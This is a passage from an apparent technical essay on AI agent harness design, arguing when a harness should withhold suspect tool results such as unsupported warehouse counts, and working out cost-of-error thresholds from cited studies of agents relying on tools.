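p > 0.32
```

### When the harness should decide

The harness applies a rule the same way whichever model it runs, so a company that replaces its model doesn't have to test whether the new one acts on warnings, as Sol mostly did and Luna didn't.

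Better models won't necessarily solve the problem. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) tested agents that could use a graph neural network, a model that classifies items from their links to other items. Stronger agents followed its output more completely, even where they could have done better using their own abilities. The study concludes that selective use of tools "should be engineered rather than expected to emerge from scale". However, it tested only open-weight models, and in Zhao and colleagues' reservation tests, the newest models always opened the second record when they saw a count of two.

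The harness can also withhold just the unsupported total, as in the earlier result with `units_all_warehouses` set to null, and name a tool that queries the northern warehouse. Dip and colleagues' count tasks had only one number to withhold, so they can't show how well partial withholding would work.

Whether to withhold a suspect result also depends on the cost of an error. Suppose a correct answer is worth one point, an abstention is worth nothing, and a wrong answer costs `c` points. On faulty runs, withholding is worthwhile if `c` exceeds the number of correct answers lost for each wrong one prevented. Dip and colleagues' results give these thresholds, including one from a test in which agents had to list records instead of counting them:

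```
original count faults:  (16.4 - 2.4) / (74.0 - 1.7)   = 0.2
new count faults:       (38.9 - 19.0) / (61.1 - 24.5) = 0.5
new list faults:        (56.7 - 7.1) / (37.8 - 11.5)  = 1.9
```

Withholding a count is worthwhile even if a wrong answer does only half as much harm as a correct one does good, but for a list, the harm has to be almost twice the benefit. A wrong draft list of orders may not do that much harm if an employee will check it anyway, but a wrong list of parts to scrap probably would.
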